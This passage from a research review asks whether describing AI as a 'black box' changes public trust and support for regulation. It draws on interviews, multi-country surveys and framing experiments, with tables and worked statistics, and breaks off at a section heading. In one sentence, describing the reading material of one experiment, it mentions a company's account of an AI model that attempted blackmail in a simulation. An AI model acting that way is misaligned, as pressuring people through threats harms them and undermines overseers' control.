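One of the 21 American chatbot users whom Wang and her coauthors interviewed interpreted the term "black box" differently. They had each person start booking a hotel through Google's Gemini and through ChatGPT, and then draw where their information went. One man drew an arrow from Gemini to Google and another to a shape with a question mark, which he called the "black box." It stood for unknown parties that might receive his data. He was worried about secrecy, and a clear statement from Google about who gets the data would have answered his question without explaining how the model produces its answers.

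The drawings fell into four types, according to the role that people gave the chatbot:

- **Key player.** The chatbot handles the booking itself and exchanges data with its parent company.
- **Medium.** The chatbot only passes information to the parent company, which arranges the booking.
- **Representation.** The chatbot and the parent company are one and the same.
- **Agent.** The chatbot deals directly with the booking service, and the parent company does not appear at all.

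All 21 participants drew the agent version for ChatGPT, which leaves out its maker, OpenAI. For Gemini, nine drew the agent version and the other twelve split evenly among the three other versions. Participants also trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini and had fewer concerns about it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the simpler and more uniform picture of ChatGPT led to the higher trust.

The interviews can't establish that a simple picture makes people more comfortable. The two chatbots also belong to different companies, and people had strong opinions about Google. One participant would not give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was happy to because she already knew the company. The ChatGPT booking went through Expedia, a familiar travel company. The researchers note that company reputations influenced what people drew. Still, a simple picture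 could make people more comfortable, because a person who leaves the company out of it has one fewer party to worry about and perhaps one fewer to hold responsible.

*Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions (2025)*, a study of knowledge workers, found that how people described their stance toward chatbots often differed from how they related to them in use. For example, someone might call a chatbot a mere tool in an interview and then defer to it as they would to a senior colleague. The folk theories people give in interviews are therefore an uncertain guide to how much they rely on AI.

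### Objective machines and bad actors

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, looked for the assumptions behind such theories in 25 two-hour interviews with members of the public. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) reports on these interviews, which focused on AI in policing, child welfare and health care.

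The interviewees described AI in terms of inputs and outputs. Someone "fed" it data, and it "spits out" a result. They had little idea that an algorithm in between played an important part. This is almost exactly an engineer's black box, but it did not worry them because they did not think anything could go wrong between input and output. They reasoned that accurate data would give accurate results, so the important thing was to have qualified people enter the data.

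Some also saw AI as a fortune teller that could sense a crime, an illness or a case of child abuse before it happened, and they mostly welcomed this. One suggested implanting chips in at-risk children so that social workers could watch over them around the clock. People rarely mentioned fears of a surveillance state. Those who thought AI had uncanny powers tended to have confidence in it, as did those who compared it to genies and fairy godmothers in the metaphor study.

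This confidence rested on two beliefs about technology in general. People thought of it as objective, a product of science and numbers without the emotions that distort human judgment, and they assumed that its makers meant well. When AI caused harm, they therefore blamed a "glitch" or someone who had misused the tool. To prevent harm, they favored training users and having technology companies check their own products. They also supported government regulation, but mainly to watch for people and companies acting in bad faith.

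According to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), people blame the person using AI rather than the technology, the company or the market behind it. They therefore focus on controlling "bad actors" and underestimate the need for government to regulate the industry.

If this account is right, the black-box description contradicts what many people assume, because a system whose makers cannot explain its results is hard to see as a reliable instrument that fails only through glitches or misuse. People who accepted the description would have a reason to blame someone other than the user, perhaps the company that released a product it did not understand. But the description could also strengthen another assumption in the 2026 brief, that AI is separate from humans and opposed to them. The institute argues that this belief makes AI seem much more independent of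 people than it is and hides their role in designing and applying it. Someone who already holds this belief might take "nobody understands it" as confirmation that the machine acts on its own, and blame the machine.

The evidence for these assumptions is weaker than confident references to "the public" suggest. Conklin and her coauthors do not say how many of the 25 people held each view, and they published before ChatGPT existed. Before interviewing the public, the institute asked researchers and advocates what people should understand about AI, and it then described departures from those ideas as obstacles. Its claim that people underestimate the need for regulation therefore means that they want less regulation than these experts do. The interviews cannot show that believing technology is objective reduces people's support for regulation. The institute later tested messages on larger samples,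 but those tests ended in August 2024, according to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

The fatalism in the 2021 interviews came from beliefs about technological progress and wealth, rather than from finding AI incomprehensible. Some people thought that technology always advances and that AI would almost inevitably replace human work. Others thought of AI as something that money buys, with expensive devices for the rich and cheap automated services for the poor. Conklin and colleagues warn that people who see this divide as natural may conclude that nobody can change it. Learning how a chatbot works would not necessarily make them less resigned.

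## Opinion surveys on unpredictability, knowledge and support for regulation

Unlike interviews, surveys can measure how common an opinion is and which other opinions go with it. If the black-box description increases demand for oversight, people who find AI unpredictable or hard to understand should want more regulation than other people. The survey evidence for this is weak. People who find AI's effects unpredictable attach more importance to safety, but they are no more likely to say AI needs regulating. People who know more about AI want regulation more than people who know less.

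### Nine choices between proposed rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They first asked how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation," on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint of 4.

They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Every proposal had three features:

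- its purpose, which was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- who would write the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international

One person might have to choose between a national safety rule written by technology firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. Another might see the same purposes with the other features swapped. Over some 128,000 pairs these differences even out, so if people choose safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason. The researchers measured its effect as a gap:

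gap = share of safety proposals chosen − share of innovation proposals chosen

People chose about 56 percent of the safety proposals they saw and 44 percent of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 points. They preferred governments over technology firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety over another purpose. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so one won and one lost whichever purpose people preferred, which shrinks the gap. The same figures imply that when the purposes differed, people chose safety about 61 percent of the time.

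| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Gap in favor of safety (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 |
| India | 4.77 | 3 |

The gaps in China and India are small enough to be due to chance. The small gap in China is striking because Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. Wanting AI regulated and wanting the rules to put safety first are evidently separate opinions, so a belief about AI could affect one without affecting the other.

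### What people who find AI unpredictable want

Before respondents made their choices, Lundgren and Tallberg asked them how predictable or unpredictable "the consequences of AI are for human society." They predicted in advance that people who answered on the unpredictable side of the scale would prefer safety more strongly than those on the predictable side, and the results supported this.

People who found AI unpredictable did not tend to want more regulation, however. The correlation between the two answers was −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. One answer therefore accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in the other. The paper's abstract mentions only the link with safety, so someone who reads only the abstract could wrongly conclude that unpredictability makes people demand regulation.

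The negative correlation between finding AI unpredictable and wanting it regulated probably means little. A high number meant "predictable" on one question and "agree" on the next, so anyone who ticked high numbers throughout would seem to find AI predictable and want it regulated. This would produce a small negative correlation. Some careless answering is likely, since about 39 percent of the sample failed a demanding attention check. The safest conclusion is that the two opinions are unrelated.

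The question also differs from the black-box description because it concerns AI's effects on society, not its hidden workings. Someone who believes that engineers understand a chatbot perfectly well could still find its effect on jobs impossible to forecast. A loan applicant could also be confident that a bank's model will turn down people like her, even if she believes that nobody can explain it. Lundgren and Tallberg note that their result is consistent with psychological research on "perceived opacity" as a source of resistance to AI, but they did not measure perceived opacity.

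### People who know more want more regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted AI regulated because they didn't understand it. They asked three multiple-choice questions: which of several items was an AI application (face recognition), which company was known for developing AI (Anthropic), and which of several outcomes was a feared consequence of AI (convincing fake videos). About 23 percent of people got all three right. On the 7-point scale, they agreed that AI requires regulation 0.26 points more strongly than other people with similar demographics, political views, trust and perceptions of risk, and their odds of agreeing were about 1.7 times as high. Their preference for safety over innovation was about the same as everyone else's.

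These questions test familiarity with AI news more than knowledge of how AI works. Someone could answer all three correctly and still believe, as many people in the Searchlight poll did, that a chatbot looks up its replies in a database. One question also asks people to recognize a harm, and people who can recognize it may be more likely to support rules against it.

The result still counts against the idea that ignorance drives demand for regulation, but it counts less against the idea that the black-box description drives it. This is because people who follow AI news are the most likely to have heard that developers can't fully explain their own models, while many others seem to assume that somebody can. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask people whether they think developers understand their AI models and compare the answers with their views on regulation.

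Using AI seems to have little effect on support for regulation, or possibly to reduce it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 71 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 63 percent of heavy users. The difference could be due to chance, although heavy users were also the least likely to say this in the spring, when the center interviewed mostly the same people.

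Asking people how well they understand AI would not be a good substitute for testing them, because their answers may only reflect how much they use it. Katherine Ognyanova, quoted in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, concluded from a survey of 5,154 adults in summer 2026 that using AI seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

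### Dread and the unknown

Research on other hazards suggests why unpredictability might matter so little. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly and controllable they were. Two factors, which Slovic called "dread risk" and "unknown risk," accounted for much of the pattern in the ratings. Hazards score high on dread risk if people see them as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in who bears the risk and who benefits. They score high on unknown risk if people see them as unobservable, new, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

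Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dread and how unknown they seemed. Microwave ovens seemed fairly unknown, but few people dreaded them. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it, while how unknown it seemed mattered much less.

On this account, calling AI mysterious would mainly make it seem more unknown, which would do little to increase demand for regulation. The effect could be larger if listeners concluded from this that nobody controls AI, because lack of control is part of dread. A speaker who says that nobody can explain how a model reaches its answers could therefore get a different reaction from one who adds that nobody can stop what it might do.

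The seven-country figures loosely fit this account. Support for regulation had a correlation of 0.11 with seeing AI as a risk and −0.07 with seeing its consequences as unpredictable. Both correlations are weak, and neither question measures exactly what Slovic's factors do. Slovic's finding is also about differences between hazards, averaged over people. People could, on average, dread nuclear power more than microwave ovens and want it regulated more strictly, even if the most frightened individuals did not want the strictest rules. Researchers have to check separately whether the pattern holds between individuals for AI.

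*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to compare perceived risk from AI with support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds, such as AI smarter than humans. It measured perceived risk by agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.

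Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both a slowdown and bans. Among people with similar demographics, exposure to AI and trust, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher on support for bans. No other factor reached 0.2. Adding perceived risk to the analysis increased the share of variation explained from 28 to 46 percent for a slowdown and from 20 to 46 percent for bans.

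People who expect AI to cause human extinction have an obvious reason to want it slowed down, which partly explains this link. The analysis also did not measure how mysterious people found AI, so it can't compare dread with the unknown. It does confirm that people who expect serious harm want strong measures, whatever they think about how AI works.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a German survey of 1,506 people interviewed by telephone in June 2023. The interviewers asked whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable, a question closer to the boundary between the two factors. They also asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

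The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect related answers. Each answer has a table of probabilities that depends on the answers pointing to it, so the researchers could fix one answer and calculate how the others would change. They summarized each influence with an index:

S = variance of the average outcome across the answers to one question / total variance of the outcome

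Fear of uncontrollable AI had by far the highest index for opinions on how strict the EU rules were, at 87.7 percent, but its index for opinions on whether there should be legal requirements at all was 0.4 percent.

The 87.7 percent is useful for ranking influences, but it overstates how much this fear determines what people think of the rules. According to the paper's probabilities, 48 percent of people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 14 percent of those who somewhat disagreed and 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. That difference is large, but it accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in whether people thought the rules were not strict enough.

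More than three-quarters of the sample had not heard of the EU rules, so many people were probably expressing a general feeling about AI rather than judging the law. The arrows do not establish causes, since a person might fear losing control of AI because the rules seem weak. Still, the result fits the idea that seeing AI as mysterious affects views on regulation mainly when people take the mystery to mean a loss of control.

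### Wanting rules from a government they distrust

Most Americans already want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey from summer 2026, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said it had done about the right amount and 8 percent said it had done too much. In a spring survey by YouGov (2026), 48 percent wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27 percent somewhat more. In a May poll of registered voters, 77 percent said it was "extremely" or "very" urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

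Majorities in both parties share this view, with 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans behind Annenberg's overall figure of 68 percent. People who expect harm from AI are also more likely to hold it, as Bullock and colleagues would predict. In an earlier survey, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 83 percent of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little. Among the small group who expected a very positive effect, 43 percent still agreed.

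Most Americans, however, doubt that the government can regulate AI well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 67 percent of adults in a February Pew Research Center survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. In the same survey, 59 percent lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, almost the same share as in 2023.

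If 68 percent of adults think the government has done too little and 67 percent doubt that it can regulate effectively, at least a third must hold both opinions. But doubts about the government are not good evidence that people think AI is impossible to control. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. The change of president in January 2025 is a likelier explanation than a change in how mysterious each party finds AI. Low confidence in regulators may therefore reflect dislike of the president rather than fatalism about AI.

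Bullock and colleagues found that, among people with similar trust in AI and its makers, those who trusted governments more were more supportive of a slowdown and bans. Without that adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they also tended to trust AI and AI companies. People who trusted AI more were less supportive of both measures.

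The main measure of government trust also included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Its adjusted link with support for a slowdown was 0.16, compared with 0.08 for trust alone. People may therefore be more willing to support restrictions if they believe a government could enforce them. A black-box description that weakened this belief could reduce support for a slowdown even if it made people more alarmed.

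### How high support hides an effect

High support leaves little room for an increase, as in Liu and Chen's fraud experiments, and the size of this problem is easy to calculate. Researchers often express an effect on a yes-or-no answer as a change in the odds, which are the share of people who say yes divided by the share who say no:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that hearing AI called a black box multiplies the odds of supporting regulation by 1.3. If 50 percent of people supported regulation beforehand, the odds rise from 1 to 1.3, and support rises to 1.3 / 2.3, or about 57 percent. If 80 percent supported it beforehand, the odds rise from 4 to 5.2, and support rises to 5.2 / 6.2, or about 84 percent. The same effect on the odds increases support by about 7 percentage points in the first case and about 4 in the second.

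The last column of the table shows roughly how many people an experiment would need in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

| Support before (%) | Support after (%) | Increase (percentage points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.5 | 6.5 | 900 |
| 80 | 83.9 | 3.9 | 1,500 |
| 90 | 92.1 | 2.1 | 2,800 |

American opinion is now closer to the second row than the first. The German survey matches the third row, with 90 percent in favor of legal requirements for AI. Such high support may be one reason why fear of uncontrollable AI seemed to make no difference to whether Germans wanted rules. An experiment with a few hundred people in each group could easily miss a real effect on support for regulation.

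A drop in support would be somewhat easier to detect than a rise. If a description made people fatalistic and divided the odds of support by 1.3, support would fall from 80 percent to about 75.5 percent, a slightly larger change than the rise in the table.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking how strict rules should be instead of whether there should be any. Only 32 percent of the German sample thought the EU rules were not strict enough, so opinions had plenty of room to differ, and this was the question on which fear of losing control mattered. Researchers can also make people choose between proposals. In the seven-country experiment, people rated even innovation-focused proposals above the midpoint on average, but someone who liked every proposal still had to pick one from each pair.

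## Experiments that change how AI is described

An experiment is needed to show whether a description of AI changes people's opinions, because surveys can show only which opinions go together. No published experiment appears to vary only the claim that nobody understands AI. The closest ones vary how dangerous AI sounds, what it is called or whether it sounds human.

Some of these experiments change the wording but keep the facts the same, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did when they called crime a beast or a virus. Others change the content by giving one group claims that another group doesn't read. Calling AI a "black box" would change the wording, while adding the claim that nobody understands AI would change the content.

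### A sentence of hope or warning

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of 1,936 US adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" frame, which said that, according to some people, AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read a "Pandora's box" frame, which said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity." A third group read both frames, and a control group read neither.

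People then said how strongly they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scoring of the ban question and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more support for AI.

| Message | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

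The hopeful-message and warning groups differed significantly from each other (d = 0.17), but neither differed significantly from the control group. The original crime experiments were weaker because they had no control group and could show only the difference between their message groups.

The researchers also showed most people pictures of either the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly-looking robots, or murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no difference on average, though they seemed to strengthen a message that matched them. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful message with the virtual assistants and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the warning with the murderous machines. These were the extremes of 16 combinations, each seen by roughly 120 people, so the gap probably overstates the effect.

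The warning was about AI's danger rather than its opacity, and people can fear that AI will end humanity while still assuming that its makers know how it works. The experiment also didn't test a metaphor, because no participant read the words "Pandora's box." The question about a ban comes closest to measuring demand for oversight, but Bingaman and colleagues report the answers only as part of the combined score.

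### Human-like wording and a text about catastrophe

A single sentence may be too little to change anyone's view of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave each person seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and questioned them before and after the reading. They excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine questions correctly on a reading test, which left 815 people.

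Four of the five sets of articles were neutral explanations. Two were about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version in human-like language and one in plain language. A language model that struggles with arithmetic and then has "an epiphany" in the human-like version has low accuracy that suddenly improves in the plain one. The fifth set, which the researchers left unedited, warned of catastrophic risks from AI. It included a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears and a company's account of a model that attempted blackmail in a simulation.

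To judge the results, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor for each outcome:

BF = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

Hou and her coauthors used Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that an effect is absent. They treated a value above 3 as evidence of an effect, a value below 1/3 as evidence of no effect, and anything in between as inconclusive. A Bayes factor depends on the size of effect that researchers have in mind. They took one-eighth of the answer scale as a small but meaningful effect, so their results provide less evidence about much smaller effects.

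The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers pooled the two subjects, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, confidence in safety testing, and views of AI's impact on society. The evidence was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether people expect AI to teach children as well as human teachers do.

The text about catastrophic risk did change opinions. On a five-point scale, its readers' average view of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 (Bayes factor about 147,000). Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85 (Bayes factor 37). The effect on confidence was probably larger than that drop suggests, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The four other groups answered the same questions, and their confidence rose slightly. Compared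 with them, readers of the risk text lost about half a point.

In a series of short scenarios, readers of the risk text ranked how responsible the user, the AI system, and its "developer or deployer" were when AI caused harm. The evidence favored no change in the rankings of users and of developers or deployers, and was inconclusive for the AI system. Because developers and deployers shared one category, the experiment could not detect a shift of blame between them, such as from a bank that uses a model to the company that built it.

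### Texts that say nobody understands the models

Both language-model texts contained a black-box description. People read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain one. Both texts also said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had surprised its makers. One correct answer in the reading test was that researchers treat very large models "as black-box experiments." Since everyone who read about language models read the black-box claim, the experiment can't isolate its effect.

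Hou and colleagues published the average scores for every group, so a rough comparison is still possible. The recommendation texts mainly described how companies use customer data to make recommendations. If the black-box claim has a strong effect, people who read about language models should have changed more than people who read about recommendation systems. The table combines the human-like and plain versions and shows the average change on five-point scales.

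| Opinion | Language models | Recommendation systems | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.35 | −0.72 | −0.14 |
| Testing can make AI safer | +0.22 | +0.14 | −0.32 |
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.40 |

Scores in the first row fell in every group because the questions about control were harder to agree with after the reading than before it. One question beforehand was whether AI can influence people's opinions, while one afterward was whether humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off. The drop therefore does not mean that reading about AI reassured everyone, and only the differences between groups are informative.

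On that basis, people who read about language models ended up 0.37 points more worried about losing control than people who read about recommendation systems. Hou and her coauthors did not test this difference, but the p-values they report for other comparisons imply a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the same reasoning, the risk text probably also increased worry about losing control, although their own before-and-after test was inconclusive.

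Something other than the black-box claim may have caused the difference between the language-model and recommendation groups. One of the three later questions asked whether AI may act in ways "not fully understood by anyone." People who had just read this about language models may have agreed because they remembered reading it. To account for the whole gap, their answers to that question would have to average about 1.1 points higher than the other group's, which is a large difference on a five-point scale but possible. The individual responses are public, so other researchers could check this.

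The texts also differ in other ways. Both language-model texts described AI's risks as "formidable," and people can more easily imagine losing control of something that converses and writes code than of something that suggests films. A cleaner experiment would keep the language-model text and remove only the statements that nobody understands the models.

The other two rows show no sign that the claim alarmed people about AI in general. After reading that nobody fully understands language models, people became slightly more positive about AI's impact on society and slightly more confident in safety testing, about as much as people who read about recommendation systems. The claim may have alarmed them while something else in the text offset the effect. The last article, for instance, was OpenAI's announcement of a new model, which reported impressive results in science and mathematics and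 described the model's safety training.

If the claim had any effect here, it was probably on fear of losing control. This would fit the survey evidence, in which that fear was associated with wanting stricter rules but a general sense of unpredictability was not. However, Hou and her coauthors did not ask about regulation. Confidence in safety testing is not a measure of support for regulation, since people might demand tests whether or not they expect them to work well.

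### Messages about particular harms and benefits

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) asked about regulation in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They assigned 2,142 Americans to read a paragraph about AI's environmental benefits, a paragraph about its environmental harms, or nothing. The first group read that AI could help cut energy use in buildings by 40 percent if governments also adopted efficiency policies and cleaner power. The second read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In both of these groups, half were told that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from a news article, but the source made little difference.

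The paragraphs changed people's views of AI's environmental impact much more than their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive paragraph made readers' views of the impact 20.5 points more favorable than the control group's, and the negative paragraph made them 29.4 points less favorable. Support for regulation rose by 5.4 points among people who read the negative paragraph and fell by 4.2 points among those who read the positive one.

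The evidence that positive messages reduced support for regulation is weak, although the researchers list this effect in their abstract. A fall this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, even on the one-tailed test they used. Only the version attributed to a news article passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a fall of 6.0 points. The evidence that negative messages increased support is stronger, but it also comes from a one-tailed test.

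A larger American experiment in May 2024 found a similar pattern. About 1,700 people read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, education and public safety. Another 1,330 read only a definition of AI. The article about risks increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The article about benefits did not detectably change it.

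The table puts both experiments on the same footing by expressing each change as a percentage of the full length of the answer scale.

| What people read | Belief that AI's effects are good | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on environmental costs | −14.7 | +2.7 |
| Paragraph on environmental benefits | +10.3 | −2.1 (possibly chance) |
| News article on risks | −13.3 | +3.5 |
| News article on benefits | +6.7 | No detectable change |

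In both experiments, bad news changed beliefs about AI roughly four to five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Brugman and her coauthors pooled studies of political metaphors and also found larger effects on beliefs than on policy attitudes. Support for regulation may have changed less because many people already favored it for other reasons. In the environmental experiment, the control group's average support was already 42 on a scale from −100 to 100.

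The figures for the news articles may be too high. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so its less attentive members stayed in the comparison. Each article also covered several subjects, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's minds.

In the environmental experiment, people who read any of the paragraphs rated themselves about 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment, on a 0 to 100 scale, than people who read nothing. The positive and negative paragraphs both had this effect, but support for regulation rose after one and, if anything, fell after the other. Feeling less informed therefore did not consistently increase support for regulation. Feeling uninformed is different from believing that experts don't understand AI, but the result is another reason to doubt that a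 sense of ignorance creates demand for rules by itself.

### Labels, tone and comparisons

Wording sometimes affects opinions about AI, at least when people know little else about the system. In most experiments on automated decisions, participants read only a line or two about the system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) suspected that the choice of term could therefore affect the results. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, they compared ten terms from earlier research, including "algorithm," "computer program," "artificial intelligence," "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model."

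In the first of two studies, 397 people rated what they associated with a term for a system, without being told what the system did. One rating was complexity, which the researchers defined as how hard a system is to understand, including how it works and how people design it. This is close to perceived opacity, and it varied with the term. In the second study, 622 people read short stories about a system that made decisions at work, such as whom to hire. The term used for the system affected how people evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

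A single word can therefore make a system seem harder to understand. But the two results come from separate groups of people, so they don't show whether people trust a system less because they find it harder to understand. Someone who reads "black box" in a long article also has much more information about the system than someone who sees only a label.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, tested wording and content in the same article. They gave 862 people in Germany a news story about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed the benefits and another the risks. Each version came in three forms, which described the chatbot as machine-like (precise and objective), as human-like (warm and empathetic) or as neither. People rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point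 scale.

The researchers conclude that these cues had a stronger and more consistent influence than whether the story was about benefits or risks. In their regressions, the cues mattered mainly in the story about risks. The table shows trust compared with people who read about risks and saw no cue.

| Description of the chatbot | Story about risks | Story about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0 | +0.43 |
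| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |

Machine-like language increased trust in the risk story by about as much as replacing the risks with benefits did, but it did not increase trust in the benefit story. The researchers attribute its effect to a "machine heuristic," the assumption that machines are systematic and accurate. Many of the people Conklin and her coauthors interviewed seemed to share this assumption when they described technology as objective. Some black-box descriptions could have a similar effect if they present AI as a cold, technical device, although "black box" is not a compliment like "precise" or "objective."

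There is also some doubt about how carefully people answered. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed 73.5 percent of the sample, so they raised the limit to five blocks before looking at the results. In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI's benefits or risks for the labor market and then used a chatbot. Neither the article nor the chatbot's human-like or machine-like design directly changed how much they trusted it. Descriptions may matter less once people can judge a system for themselves.

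Broader comparisons can also change what people think a model is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes. One video presented language models as machines with an internal mechanism that produces text, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions. Participants then rated the extent to which the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as forming intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

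Only the companion video changed these ratings. People who watched it gave the models an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The gap remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. A second experiment, with 604 people nine months later, produced the same result.

The machine video is the most relevant here because it explained how a model produces text, which is the opposite of describing it as a black box. Compared with people who watched nothing, its viewers felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Their trust in the models' output was not reliably higher. In the second experiment, viewers of this video were less likely to follow a chatbot's answers when those answers contradicted themselves.

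Chen and colleagues didn't test a video that presents language models as mysterious, so their results don't show that calling AI a black box makes people less confident and less careful. Viewers of the tool video also became more confident, so some of the benefit may come from learning anything about language models. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask about regulation.

### Does content matter more than wording?

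Hou and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that content changes opinions more than wording does, because participants answered the same questions whether their texts differed in content or in wording. They also cite two earlier experiments in which human-like or trust-related language made no overall difference to judgments of AI products. But their comparison was uneven, because the text about catastrophe shared nothing with the other articles and its writers had good reason to want readers to worry. The two versions of each explanation made the same claims, and there was no clear reason to expect human-like verbs to make people want a particular policy. A fairer comparison would measure the effect of adding one fact against the effect of changing one phrase.

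Content does not always have much effect either. Bingaman and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning of dangers including the possible end of humanity, but it changed support for AI by less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The texts that changed opinions more were longer and gave details, such as Ireland's electricity use. Length and detail may explain part of the apparent advantage of content.

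The wording of a description can be hard to separate from the information it gives. Calling a chatbot precise and objective, for example, makes a claim about the quality of its answers. The ten labels that Langer and colleagues compared probably suggested different kinds of technology to people who knew nothing else about the system. Wording seems to matter most when readers take information from it. The phrase "black box" could therefore have some effect on people who have never heard that developers can't fully explain their models, and almost none in an article that already explains this.

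The content that changed opinions in these experiments described harms or benefits of AI. The claim that nobody understands AI mentions neither, so its effect may depend on whether the rest of an article leads readers to think about danger or celebrates what AI can do.

After reading mock news articles about AI's risks, people agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This suggests that fear of harm made them put more weight on understanding. No study has tested the reverse, whether hearing that scientists lack this understanding would make people more afraid.

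## Message tests that explain AI instead of stressing mystery

Groups that campaign on AI run their own experiments, mainly to find out what to tell the public. The largest set comes from the FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners to explain AI as a computer process that people design and run, nearly the opposite of calling it a black box. The institute's surveys didn't test a message that nobody understands AI. They compare an explanation with no message at all, so they can't show whether explaining AI works better than stressing its mystery.

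### Thirty-two messages and a group that read nothing

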